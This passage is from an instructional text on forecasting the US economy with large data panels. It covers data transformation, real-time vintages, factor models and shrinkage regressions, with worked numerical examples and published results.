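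Code 5 gives the approximate monthly growth rate, and code 6 gives the change in that rate. Code 7 is close to code 6 but avoids logarithms, which are undefined for negative numbers. This matters for non-borrowed reserves, which fell below zero in 2008.

The next table applies codes 5 and 6 to invented index values. The transformed values are multiplied by 100, so they read as percentages.

| Month | Industrial production | Code 5 | Consumer prices | Code 5 | Code 6 |
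|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100.0 | – | 320.0 | – | – |
| February | 100.5 | 0.499 | 320.6 | 0.187 | – |
| March | 100.2 | −0.299 | 321.6 | 0.311 | 0.124 |
| April | 101.0 | 0.795 | 322.0 | 0.124 | −0.187 |

Prices are still rising in April, but code 6 turns negative because they are rising more slowly than in March. Code 6 also amplifies measurement errors. If the March index were 0.1 percent too high, code 5 would be 0.1 points too high in March and 0.1 too low in April. Code 6 would be off by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 points in March, April and May.

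### Removing outliers, filling gaps and standardising

The next step is to look for outliers in the transformed series, which McCracken and Ng define as values more than ten interquartile ranges from the series' median. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If monthly payroll growth has a median of 0.2 percent and quartiles of 0.1 and 0.3 percent, the limits are −1.8 and 2.2 percent. For a normal distribution, ten interquartile ranges are more than 13 standard deviations, so the rule affects only very unusual months.

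Real events caused the extreme values in some of those months. Payrolls fell by about 14 percent in April 2020, and the rule would delete that value as if it were a data error. In FRED-QD, the rule flagged 30 values, 17 of them from 2008 to 2010 and mostly for bank reserves. Deleting the 30 values hardly changed the largest factors. Six recession quarters from 1975, 1980 and 2008–09 still accounted for 20 percent of the total influence on the estimated factors.

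Outliers are treated as missing values, along with the gaps already in the file. The simplest way to fill in a missing value is to use the series' own mean. A better way is to estimate it from the other series using factors, repeating the calculation until the estimates stop changing. Neither method works well for a series that is missing several decades of data. McCracken and Ng show that dropping four series from their 2015 file leaves a complete panel of 130 series from January 1960 to December 2014.

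The last step is to standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If industrial production growth has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.7, April's 0.795 becomes (0.795 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.85. Without this step, methods based on the largest movements in the panel would mostly reflect the series whose units produce the largest numbers. For example, a rise in the unemployment rate from 4.0 to 4.2 is a change of 0.2, whereas a 0.2 percent rise in payrolls is a log change of only 0.002.

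In an out-of-sample test, the medians, quartiles, means and standard deviations must come only from data available at each forecast date. Computing them once for the whole sample is a common form of leakage, the use of information from after the forecast date.

### How much the choice of codes matters

The default codes largely follow Stock and Watson's earlier choices. To check whether those choices still suit the data, McCracken and Ng used FRED-QD to compare forecasts based on the default codes with forecasts based on codes chosen by a unit root test. This test checks whether a series wanders without returning to a stable mean. They repeated it at every forecast date, using only the latest 27 years or so of data.

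McCracken and Ng forecast eight targets one and four quarters ahead, from 1985 to 2018. For each target and horizon, they tried all 127 combinations of seven factors under both sets of codes. The benchmark was an autoregression with four lags and the default codes. Among the ten most accurate models for each target and horizon, 64 of 80 used the default codes when forecasting output, unemployment and the federal funds rate, but only 19 of 80 did when forecasting the four price indices.

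The difference for prices arises because the defaults assign price indices code 6, which treats inflation as a series that wanders, while the test usually preferred code 5, which treats inflation as returning to a mean. If inflation does return to a mean, code 6 discards its level, the most useful information for predicting where it will go next. McCracken and Ng cite two machine-learning studies from 2019, by Medeiros and colleagues and by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, that also forecast inflation better without differencing a second time.

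The gains were uneven. For consumer prices four quarters ahead, the ten best models all used test-based codes and had relative RMSEs of 0.90 to 0.93. For GDP at the same horizon, the best model had a relative RMSE of 0.86 with test-based codes and 0.89 with the defaults. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because McCracken and Ng selected the best models after seeing the results.

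For producer prices, the best models cut RMSE by 23 percent at the four-quarter horizon. But all 128 models with test-based transformation codes significantly beat the benchmark, including an autoregression with no factors. Changing one code in the benchmark would therefore have achieved part of the apparent gain from a large panel.

Using a different version of the unit root test changed the codes and, according to McCracken and Ng, the forecasting results. It assigned code 6 to many output series, and the resulting factors explained less of the panel's variation. A sensible starting point is to keep the default codes for most series, try both code 5 and code 6 for prices, and allow the same choice for the benchmark.

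### Vintages and the cost of using only the latest file

The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers monthly vintages of FRED-MD starting in August 1999 and of FRED-QD starting in May 2018. FRED-MD dates from 2015, so the earlier vintages were presumably reconstructed from archived releases. Carriero and colleagues evaluate their forecasts against the vintage published about six months after each target month.

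Using only the latest file makes most models look better than they were. Suppose a target y equals a predictor x plus noise, and the final revised x and the noise each have a variance of 1. The first release of x equals the final value plus an error with a variance of 0.25. The table shows the expected squared error of three forecasts and their RMSE relative to always predicting the mean, which has an expected squared error of 2.

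| Forecast | Squared error | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the latest file: revised x, coefficient 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Real forecast: first release of x, coefficient 1 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| Real forecast: first release of x, coefficient 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.77 |

The test on revised data shows a 29 percent cut in RMSE, while the forecaster would have achieved 21 percent. Shrinking the coefficient to allow for the unreliable first release closes only a little of this gap. Using the vintage available at each date makes the test realistic, but it does not automatically shrink the coefficient. Every vintage combines well-revised figures for old months with first releases for the newest ones, so the regression is still estimated mostly on revised data.

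Carriero and colleagues cite similar evidence from Ghysels and colleagues (2018), who found that macroeconomic series predicted bond returns much less well with real-time data.

The latest file also contains different series from those a past forecaster had. Carriero and colleagues count 112 series in the August 1999 vintage and 126 in the December 2024 vintage, so they add each series to their test when it first appears. Today's file omits the purchasing managers' surveys, which a forecaster could consult in 2010.

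The archived vintages have flaws too. The St. Louis Fed deleted the S&P industrial index from all of them in April 2024, and it revised four vintages from 2016–17 after reaching an agreement over Moody's bond yields. The file mistakenly included initial claims for unemployment benefits without seasonal adjustment until August 2015, and two CPI series had the same problem until April 2017. If a model is estimated on vintages from before and after those dates, a seasonal pattern would disappear from its training data. The vacancy index changed definition in September 2017, when the bank switched to survey data from December 2000 onward. Carriero and colleagues also note that the standard transformation codes rely on the full revised sample, a small departure from a pure real-time test.

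### Series that researchers often drop

Carriero and colleagues leave out 14 series. They exclude eight because the source discontinued them, because they are not available every month or because their measurements are very irregular:

- the vacancy index and its ratio to unemployment
- new orders for consumer goods and for non-defence capital goods
- non-borrowed reserves
- the trade-weighted dollar
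- consumer sentiment
- the stock-market volatility index

The remaining six had publication lags of more than two months. They are real manufacturing and trade sales, the commercial paper rate and its spread, the discontinued money measure, and the S&P price-earnings ratio and dividend yield.

Short histories explain several of these choices. In the April 2026 vintage, orders for consumer goods start only in 1992 and the trade-weighted dollar in 1973. Consumer sentiment has 653 observations out of a possible 807, partly because the survey was quarterly until late 1977. Publication lags are more likely to change. Both S&P ratios run to March 2026 in that vintage, so a list of exclusions copied from an older paper may discard usable data. Counting the missing values at both ends of each column takes a minute and is a better way to decide which series to exclude.

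### The missing month of October 2025

A lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025 left some October 2025 values permanently missing from the panel. BLS did not collect that month's household survey, the source of the unemployment rate, and will not do so retroactively. It published October payrolls together with November's. BLS did not issue an October CPI release, but it later obtained most of the non-survey data and published October values for a few indices.

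In the April 2026 vintage, all ten CPI series and all nine household-survey series have no October value. Neither do two series calculated from them, the real M2 money stock and the ratio of vacancies to unemployment, so 21 series are affected, a sixth of the panel. Payrolls and the price indices for personal consumption expenditures are complete, but these price indices draw heavily on CPI data, so their October values must be partly estimated.

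When a series is differenced, one missing level leaves several values missing. A missing October level removes the October and November values under codes 2 and 5, and the October, November and December values under code 6. A forecaster can let the factor method handle these gaps or interpolate the level first. If a price index was 324 in September and 325 in November, interpolation puts October at about 324.5. This makes growth equal in October and November, so the code 6 value for November is zero by construction. Interpolation also uses the November figure, which was published only in December, so a real-time test must leave the gap open in earlier vintages.

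Interpolation cannot fix the rent data. BLS carried rents forward from April 2025, which left its rent indices unchanged in October, and then used newly collected rents for November. Measured inflation between September and November is therefore probably too low. BLS also marks missing values in its database with a dash, which software may read as text when the data are downloaded directly from the agency.

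The U.S. government shutdown of December 2018 and January 2019 mainly caused delays. The January 2019 vintage of FRED-QD was missing 87 figures for the previous quarter, compared with the usual 40 or so. A forecaster working that month had to deal with these gaps, which a test on the latest file would not reproduce.

### Panels for other countries

FRED-MD has inspired similar files for other economies. McCracken and Ng mention a Canadian version by Fortin-Gagnon and colleagues (2018). Philippe Goulet Coulombe, Massimiliano Marcellino and Dalibor Stevanović built UK-MD for the UK, and Matteo Barigozzi, Claudio Lissona and Lorenzo Tonni built EA-MD-QD for the euro area and its member countries. The forecaster can prepare these panels the same way, but has to check each file's transformation codes and whether it keeps old vintages. If a file has no old vintages, a real-time test requires collecting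 past releases from the national statistical agencies.

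## Summarising many series with a few factors

Once the series in FRED-MD are stationary and standardised, a factor model can replace them with a few weighted averages. This can work because the series tend to move together. In a recession, for example, payrolls, working hours and factory output all fall, and one number can describe most of the fall.

### The static factor model

The model splits every series into a part it shares with others and a part of its own:

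x[t] = Λf[t] + e[t]

Here x[t] is the list of N standardised values for month t, f[t] holds the r factors, and Λ is an N × r table of loadings, which measure how strongly each series responds to each factor. The product Λf[t] is the common component. The remainder, e[t], is the idiosyncratic component, which includes measurement error and the effects of events such as a strike in one industry.

Classical factor analysis assumes that the idiosyncratic components of different series are uncorrelated, which is implausible for a panel with ten versions of the consumer price index. Macroeconomists therefore use an approximate factor model, which permits some correlation as long as it stays limited as the number of series, N, grows. The model is called "static" because x[t] depends only on f[t], but it can include delayed effects by treating last month's factor as an additional factor. Nowcasters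 usually model explicitly how the factors change over time and estimate them with a Kalman filter.

### Extracting the factors by principal components

Nobody observes the factors or the loadings, so the forecaster has to estimate both. For a chosen number of factors k, principal components analysis picks the values that minimise the average squared idiosyncratic component:

V(k) = (1/NT) × sum over all series i and months t of (x[i,t] − λ[i]′f[t])²

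The calculation takes five steps:

1. Standardise each series.
2. Compute the N × N table of correlations between the series.
3. Find the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a set of N weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table and is only rescaled, by a number called the eigenvalue. Keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
4. Multiply each eigenvector, scaled to length one, by √N to obtain the loadings.
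5. For each month, multiply each series by its loading, add up the results and divide by N. This gives the factor.

Each eigenvalue divided by N is the share of the panel's total variance that its factor explains.

Suppose we have two real series (industrial production and payrolls) and two price series (consumer and producer), with a correlation of 0.6 within each pair and 0.2 across pairs. The weights (1, 1, 1, 1) form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, because every row of the correlation matrix adds up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2. The weights (1, 1, −1, −1) form another, with eigenvalue 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2. The other two eigenvalues are 0.4 each. The first factor explains 2/4 = 50 percent of the variance and the second explains 1.2/4 = 30 percent. The table applies these weights to one month of invented data.

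| Series | Loading on f1 | Loading on f2 | Value | Common component | Idiosyncratic component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Payrolls | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Consumer prices | 1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Producer prices | 1 | −1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The first factor is (0.8 + 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.0)/4 = 0.4 and the second is (0.8 + 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.0)/4 = 0.6. The common component is the sum of the two factors for production, 1.0, and the first factor minus the second for consumer prices, −0.2.

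Each factor mixes activity and prices, but f1 + f2 is the average of the two real series and f1 − f2 is the average of the two price series. These averages contain the same information as the factors, so a regression on either pair gives the same forecast. Factors are identified only up to such recombinations, so labels such as "the inflation factor" are loose descriptions. Each factor's sign is also arbitrary, and software may flip it from one month to the next.

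Averaging over many series makes the factor estimates precise. If all loadings equal 1 and the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated with variance σ², the error in the estimated factor has variance σ²/N. For the approximate model, Stock and Watson proved in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (2002) that, as N and T both grow, a forecast that uses estimated factors approaches the one that the true factors would give.

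### Filling missing values

The steps above need a complete panel. When some values are missing, researchers minimise the same sum over the observed cells only, using an iterative method called the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. McCracken and Ng apply it to FRED-MD in this way:

1. Set each missing value to the series' mean, which is zero after standardising.
2. Estimate the factors and loadings from the completed panel.
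3. Replace each missing value with its common component, λ[i]′f[t], converted back to the series' original units.
4. Recompute the means and standard deviations, standardise again and return to step 2. Stop when the factors no longer change.

Suppose the payroll figure in the example is missing, and hold the loadings fixed for simplicity. If the gap is first filled with 0, the factors are 0.1 and 0.3, which gives a new value of 0.4. Later rounds give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and the value settles at 0.8, the same as production's. With only one factor it would settle at 0.13. Filled values depend on the number of factors, although a panel of only four series exaggerates the effect. In an out-of-sample test, the forecaster must refill the gaps at each forecast date.

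### Choosing the number of factors

Another factor always lowers V(k), but it also requires N more loadings and T more factor values, all of them estimated with error. Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, proposed several criteria that balance fit against this cost. One common choice is the k that minimises

PCp2(k) = V(k) + k × σ̂² × ((N + T)/(NT)) × ln(min(N, T))

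where σ̂² is an estimate of the idiosyncratic variance, usually V at the largest k under consideration. A version called ICp2 replaces V(k) with its logarithm and drops σ̂².

McCracken and Ng's panel had N = 134 and T = 658, so the penalty for each factor is 0.044 × σ̂². They found eight factors, which left 52.4 percent of the variance unexplained. With σ̂² = 0.524, a factor has to explain at least 2.3 percent of the panel's variance to be included. The eighth explained 2.4 percent, just above that threshold.

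The penalty has to depend on both N and T because the factors are estimated. The usual BIC penalty, ln(T)/T, ignores N. In one of Bai and Ng's simulations, with 60 series, 500 periods and five true factors, PCp2 chose five factors on average, while the BIC penalty led to eight, the maximum allowed. The penalty was 0.076 under PCp2, before scaling by σ̂², and 0.012 under BIC. The new criteria were accurate once both N and T reached about 40, but much less accurate in smaller panels or when idiosyncratic noise was large.

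The estimated number of factors also tends to rise as a sample lengthens. When McCracken and Ng re-estimated it month by month, it rose from two in early 1970 to six in 1980 and later to seven or eight. The increases often coincided with recessions. But the penalty is about 0.077 × σ̂² when the data end at the start of 1970, nearly double its later value, so some of the rise would have occurred even if the economy had not changed.

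The criterion counts the factors that matter for the panel as a whole, but some of them may not help predict a particular aggregate. Forecasters therefore often apply BIC to the forecasting equation in a separate step to choose how many factors to use.

### The factor-augmented regression

The forecasting equation is a direct autoregression with the factors added:

y[t+h] = a + b[0]′f[t] + … + b[m−1]′f[t−m+1] + c[0] × g[t] + … + c[p−1] × g[t−p+1] + error

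Here y[t+h] is the target over the next h months and g[t] is the latest monthly value of the same variable. The equation, estimated by OLS, uses m months of factors and p months of the target's own past. Economists also call the result a diffusion-index forecast, after older business-cycle indexes that measured how widely an upturn or downturn had spread.

Suppose a regression of industrial production growth over the next year has a constant of 1.5, coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5 on the two factors, and a coefficient of 0.2 on current growth. If the factors are 0.4 and 0.6, as above, and current growth is 3 percent, the forecast is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 3.4 percent. The regression has four coefficients regardless of how many series the panel contains.

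For price indices with transformation code 6, the target is average inflation over the next h months minus inflation in the latest month. Lags of the target are essential in this form. If a jump in petrol prices raises inflation for one month, the target will probably be negative, and a forecaster can tell how unusual that month was only from the index's own recent history.

### Stock and Watson's test on 215 series

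Stock and Watson (2002) made factor forecasts popular with the results in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*. They used 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998 to forecast four measures of real activity and four price indices 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. For each month from January 1970, they repeated the outlier screening, factor estimation and lag selection. The test was out-of-sample but not real-time, because they used the revised data available in May 1999 throughout.

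The table gives mean squared errors, relative to an autoregression, for 12-month-ahead forecasts of four of the eight aggregates. Core prices exclude food and energy.

| Forecast | Industrial production | Employment | Consumer prices | Core consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading indicators | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Three-variable vector autoregression | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
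| One factor and own lags | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Two factors and own lags | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Factors, their lags and own lags chosen by BIC | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Factors chosen by BIC, no lags | 0.52 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 1.55 |

For industrial production, a relative MSE of 0.57 corresponds to a relative RMSE of 0.75, so the typical error fell from 4.9 percentage points to about 3.7. Two factors captured most of the gain for the real series, while a single factor was enough for inflation. Using BIC to choose the number of factors often produced worse forecasts than fixing it at one or two.

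The first factor mainly tracked output and employment. It added almost nothing to a forecast of those same variables a year ahead, presumably because an autoregression already uses recent output growth. Adding the second factor, which tracked interest-rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation, improved the forecast. A spread such as the ten-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate often turns negative before a recession, so it contains information about the future that past output lacks.

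The leading indicators were a hard benchmark for the factor forecasts to beat, since Stock and Watson had picked them partly for their record over the same decades. At 24 months, the leading indicators did worse than an autoregression for all four real series, whereas the BIC-chosen factor model had relative MSEs of 0.57 to 0.82. At six months, the factor model did about as well as the leading indicators for industrial production (0.69 against 0.70) and clearly worse for employment (0.94 against 0.75).

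The gains are also less certain than they look. The ratio of 0.57 for industrial production has a standard error of 0.27, because much of the squared error arises around recessions and the 29 years contain only a few. The ratio of 0.64 for consumer prices is more precise, with a standard error of 0.15. Using an iterated autoregression as the benchmark instead of a direct one would probably change the ratio for industrial production by only a few percent.

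*Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* used the method to forecast growth in real output and real investment, and compared the results with other forecasts, including the OECD's. Factors improved accuracy at short horizons but did not make forecasts useful any further ahead. For series this hard to predict, a large panel may improve forecasts for the next few quarters but not for later ones.

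### What eight factors from FRED-MD explain

McCracken and Ng repeated the exercise with the public panel. They estimated eight factors on data from March 1960 to December 2014, and these factors explain 47.6 percent of the panel's total variation.

| Factor | Share of variation (%) | Series it tracks most closely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | employment, industrial production |
| 2 | 6.9 | interest-rate spreads, inventories |
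| 3 | 6.6 | consumer prices |
| 4 | 5.1 | interest rates, housing |
| 5 | 4.1 | interest rates, housing permits |
| 6 | 3.6 | consumer-goods output, inventory-to-sales ratio |
| 7 | 2.9 | share prices |
| 8 | 2.4 | exchange rates |

Individual series differ widely from the averages. The first factor alone explains about 73 percent of the variation in payroll growth. All eight factors together explain more than half of the variation in 68 series, but for 22 others the idiosyncratic component accounts for about 90 percent. These 22 include bank loans, initial claims for unemployment benefits and medical-care prices.

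The next table shows the MSE of an autoregression that includes the first factor, divided by the MSE of the autoregression without it.

| Test period | h (months) | Industrial production | Employment | Consumer prices | Core consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2014 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1970–2014 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1970–2014 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
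| 1990–2014 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 1990–2014 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.71 |
| 1990–2014 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 1.22 | 1.79 |
| 2008–2014 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 2008–2014 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.31 | 3.42 |
| 2008–2014 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 1.37 | 3.66 |

The factor improved forecasts of industrial production at every horizon in every period, usually cutting the MSE by 5 to 15 percent. It improved employment forecasts in all but one case. It improved inflation forecasts over the whole period but made them worse in every case from 1990 onwards. The ratios for core prices are extreme partly because the benchmark's errors were so small. At the 12-month horizon in 2008–2014, the factor raised the RMSE from about 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points.

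This matches what happened to the Phillips curve after the mid-1980s. The first factor is essentially a measure of real activity, so the regression is a Phillips curve with a better measure of slack. It was estimated largely on data from decades when recessions brought steep falls in inflation, so it probably predicted a much bigger fall after 2008 than occurred.

Two features of the test favour the factor model. McCracken and Ng chose the lags once, using data through 2003 and the model that included the factor, and then used the same lags in the autoregression. This may seriously weaken the autoregression for employment. The first factor resembles payroll growth so closely that it can replace lags of employment itself, so the lags chosen with the factor may be too few for a model without it. In Stock and Watson's test, which chose the autoregression's lags separately, one factor did not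 improve employment forecasts at 12 months. McCracken and Ng also appear to have estimated the factors for this comparison on data through 2014, re-estimating only the regressions at each date. The loadings used for the early forecasts would then reflect later data.

The second factor was less reliable. In a related test that ended in 2003, adding it cut the 12-month MSE for industrial production from 21.14 to 14.25 over 1970–2003, but raised it from 9.22 to 11.20 over 1990–2003 alone. These averages imply that the second factor reduced the MSE from roughly 29 to 16 in the 1970s and 1980s. In the test through 2014, adding the second factor to the first raised the 12-month MSE after 1990 by 22 percent for industrial production and 33 percent for employment.

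### Noisy and overlapping series

A larger panel does not always give better factors. Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, start with a simple case, estimating a mean. The average of 40 series, each with an error variance of 1, has an error variance of 1/40 = 0.025. Adding 40 noisier series with an error variance of 4 raises the variance of the average to (40 × 1 + 40 × 4)/80² = 0.031, which is 25 percent higher, because a simple average gives the noisier series the same weight as the others. Principal components analysis has a similar weakness, since it does not reduce a series' weight merely because the series is noisy.

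Overlap has a similar effect. If a researcher includes every series twice, N doubles but the error in the factor stays the same. Real panels come close to this duplication. In a set of 147 US series like Stock and Watson's, 115 had idiosyncratic components that were correlated above 0.5 with that of at least one other series.

Boivin and Ng then removed overlapping series and forecast the same eight aggregates 12 months ahead from 1971 to 1997. The table shows average errors relative to an autoregression with four lags.

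| Series used for the factors | Number of series | Four real aggregates | Four price indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Pruned with full-sample correlations | 33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Pruned with correlations re-estimated over time | 33 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Real series only | 60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Nominal series only | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |

Pruning to 33 series seems to improve forecasts of real variables, but the series in the second row were chosen using correlations from the whole sample. When the selection was updated over time as the data changed, the gain almost disappeared and the inflation forecasts became worse. The safer conclusion is that the other 114 of the 147 series added very little. Weighting the series also had mixed results, with one scheme lowering the average for real aggregates to 0.66 but raising it for prices to 0.90.

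### Factors that explain the panel but not the target

In the last two rows of the table, three factors from the 46 nominal series (apparently prices, money, interest rates and exchange rates) forecast real activity better than factors from the whole panel did. Factors from the 60 real series did not help to forecast real activity, even though those series resemble it most closely, but they did help to forecast inflation.

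Principal components analysis does not use the target to construct factors. It ranks them by how much of the panel's variation they explain, which depends on which series the researcher collected. In the four-series example, the real series make up half of the first factor's total weight. Adding two more price series with the same correlations reduces the real series' share to 22 percent. A forecast of production based on one factor then relies mostly on prices, even though the economy has not changed.

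Boivin and Ng call this oversampling. In one simulation they created 20 series for each of two factors, one more prominent than the other, and forecast a target that depended only on the less prominent factor. A forecast using one estimated factor was no better than one that ignored the panel. Using two reduced the error by more than 70 percent. Extra factors therefore reduce the risk of omitting one that the target depends on, but each adds a coefficient to estimate, and the second factor's record after 1990 shows that including an extra factor can make forecasts less accurate.

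### Unstable loadings and unstable coefficients

Over fifty years, the loadings, which relate each series to the factors, are bound to change. Stock and Watson's theory paper shows that principal components can still estimate the factors if these changes are small and mostly unrelated across series, because the changes then average out like other idiosyncratic noise. The proof does not cover shifts that affect a large part of the panel at once.

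Their simulations used 250 series, 100 periods and five factors. A score of 1 means that the forecast matches the one based on the true factors. The score was 0.96 with constant loadings and 0.89 with considerable drift in the loadings. It fell to 0.57 when they combined drift with persistent and correlated errors, lagged factors and irrelevant series.

Drifting loadings are probably not the main reason for the failures after 1990. McCracken and Ng found that the leading factors looked much the same in panels ending in 2003, 2007, 2011 and 2013. The second factor still tracked interest-rate spreads, but spreads no longer predicted output in the same way. The coefficients of the forecasting equation had therefore changed, although the theory assumes they are constant, and a better estimate of the factor cannot correct this. The forecaster can shorten the estimation window, which makes the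 estimates noisier, or average the forecast with a simple autoregression, which reduces the gains when the factor model forecasts well.

### Targeted predictors

One reply to the problem of irrelevant factors is to consult the target before extracting them. Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed this in 2008 under the name of targeted predictors. The version known as hard thresholding works as follows:

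1. For each series in the panel, regress the target on its own lags and that one series.
2. Keep the series if the t-statistic on its coefficient is larger than a threshold such as 1.65 in absolute value.
3. Extract principal components from the series that remain.
4. Use these factors in the forecasting equation as before.

Each target gets its own factors. A forecast of industrial production might keep credit spreads and building permits and drop most of the price indices, while a forecast of inflation would keep a different set. The main alternative, soft thresholding, uses a shrinkage method to select series jointly, which avoids keeping ten near-copies of the same predictor. Ridge regression is also a shrinkage method, but it keeps every series and is closely related to factor forecasts.

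McCracken and Ng cite the 2008 study as evidence that targeting individual predictors may forecast inflation better than the first factor does. In earlier research, Stock and Watson used a cruder kind of targeting, forecasting inflation with a single factor extracted only from measures of real activity. The MSE of these forecasts was about 10 percent lower than that of their best forecasts from the full panel. However, their sample ended in the 1990s, and real activity failed to predict inflation afterwards.

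Targeting adds another way to overfit. With 126 useless series and a threshold of 1.65, about 13 would pass by chance. The selection has to be repeated at every forecast date using only the data available then, as the difference between the two pruned panels of 33 series shows. Even then, targeting picks series that predicted well in the past, so it offers little protection when a relation breaks down, as the one between spreads and output did.

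## Using every series at once with shrinkage

With shrinkage, the forecaster regresses the target on all the series together, with a penalty on large coefficients. Factor models, by contrast, compress the panel before the forecasting regression.

### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Let x[t] be the list of N standardised series, β their coefficients and SSE the quantity that OLS minimises, the sum of (y[t+h] − x[t]′β)² over the sample. The three most common shrinkage methods minimise the following instead:

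- ridge: SSE + λ × (sum of β[i]²)
- lasso: SSE + λ × (sum of |β[i]|)
- elastic net: SSE + λ1 × (sum of |β[i]|) + λ2 × (sum of β[i]²)

With λ = 0, all three reduce to OLS. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink to zero and the forecast becomes the historical mean, because the constant is not penalised. The forecaster can also exempt the target's own lags. Standardising the series matters because the size of a coefficient, and so its penalty, depends on the units of the series.

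The penalties are easiest to compare when the predictors are uncorrelated and each has a sum of squares of 1. The table shows how each penalty changes three invented OLS coefficients in this case.

| OLS | Ridge, λ = 0.4 | Lasso, λ = 0.4 | Elastic net, λ1 = λ2 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| −0.08 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge divides every coefficient by 1 + λ, so none becomes exactly zero. The lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 in absolute value to zero, so it selects variables as well as shrinking coefficients. The elastic net applies the lasso step with λ1 and then the ridge step with λ2.

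Ridge and lasso differ more when predictors are correlated. Suppose two series are identical and the best total coefficient on them is 0.6. With λ = 1, the ridge penalty is 0.36 if one series gets the whole coefficient and 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 if the two share it equally, so ridge splits it. The lasso penalty is 0.6 either way. If the series are near-copies instead of exact ones, small chance differences in the sample determine which of them the lasso keeps. The squared term in the elastic net favours splitting the coefficient, so near-copies tend to enter or leave the model together. FRED-MD has many near-copies, so this situation is very common.

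Ridge has an exact formula, β = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y, where X is the table of predictors and I is the identity matrix. The formula works even when N exceeds T. The lasso generally has no such formula, but a short loop finds its coefficients. The loop starts from any coefficients, computes the residuals, adds X′ times the residuals to the coefficients, applies the λ/2 step to each coefficient, and repeats until the coefficients stop changing. It converges if the predictors are first scaled down enough.

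### Why ridge and factor forecasts resemble each other

Any regression on the panel can be rewritten as a regression on all its principal components. Let d² be the sum of squares of one component over the sample. Ridge multiplies that component's contribution to the OLS forecast by

d²/(d² + λ)

The table shows this for three components with λ = 2 and compares the result with factor regressions, which use each component either fully or not at all.

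| d² | OLS | Ridge | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge is a factor regression with a gradual cut-off. It keeps most of the largest component, half of the middle one and almost none of the smallest. Shrinking the smaller components more makes sense because the variance of an OLS coefficient on a component is σ²/d², which is a hundred times larger for the smallest component than for the largest.

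The invented numbers are close to those of a real panel. In *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008) got their best ridge forecasts of industrial production with penalties of about 140 to 580. Each regression had roughly 108 usable months, so the penalties were 1.3 to 5.4 per month. In McCracken and Ng's panel, the first and eighth factors have sums of squares of about 21 and 3.2 per month, based on the variance they explain. A penalty of 2.7 per month would keep 89 percent of the first factor and 54 percent of the eighth.

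When a few factors drive the panel, a ridge penalty also distorts the best coefficients only slightly. Suppose each series equals one common factor plus its own noise, both with variance 1, and the target depends only on the factor, with a coefficient of 1. The best coefficient on each series is then 1/(N + 1), or 0.008 with 126 series. Ridge penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which is only 0.008, while the lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which is 0.99. As N grows, the first sum falls toward zero and the second approaches 1. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) proves a more general version, in which the sum of squared coefficients falls to zero as the factors become stronger. De Mol and colleagues proved that ridge forecasts approach the best attainable forecast as N and T grow, even if N is much larger than T, provided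 λ rises in line with N.

Ridge also shares the main weakness of factor forecasts, because its weights on the components do not depend on the target. The lasso can avoid this weakness, since it uses the target to choose series.

### Equal accuracy from different series

De Mol and colleagues tested the three approaches on 131 monthly US series. They forecast industrial production and annual consumer price inflation 12 months ahead, re-estimating each model on the latest ten years of revised data. The benchmark was a random walk with drift, which for production means constant growth. The table gives relative MSEs at the setting that worked best over the whole period, so all of them somewhat overstate the forecasts' accuracy.

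| Target and method | 1971–2002 | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, 10 factors | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 |
| Production, ridge | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Production, lasso with 10 series | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| Inflation, 3 factors | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| Inflation, ridge | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
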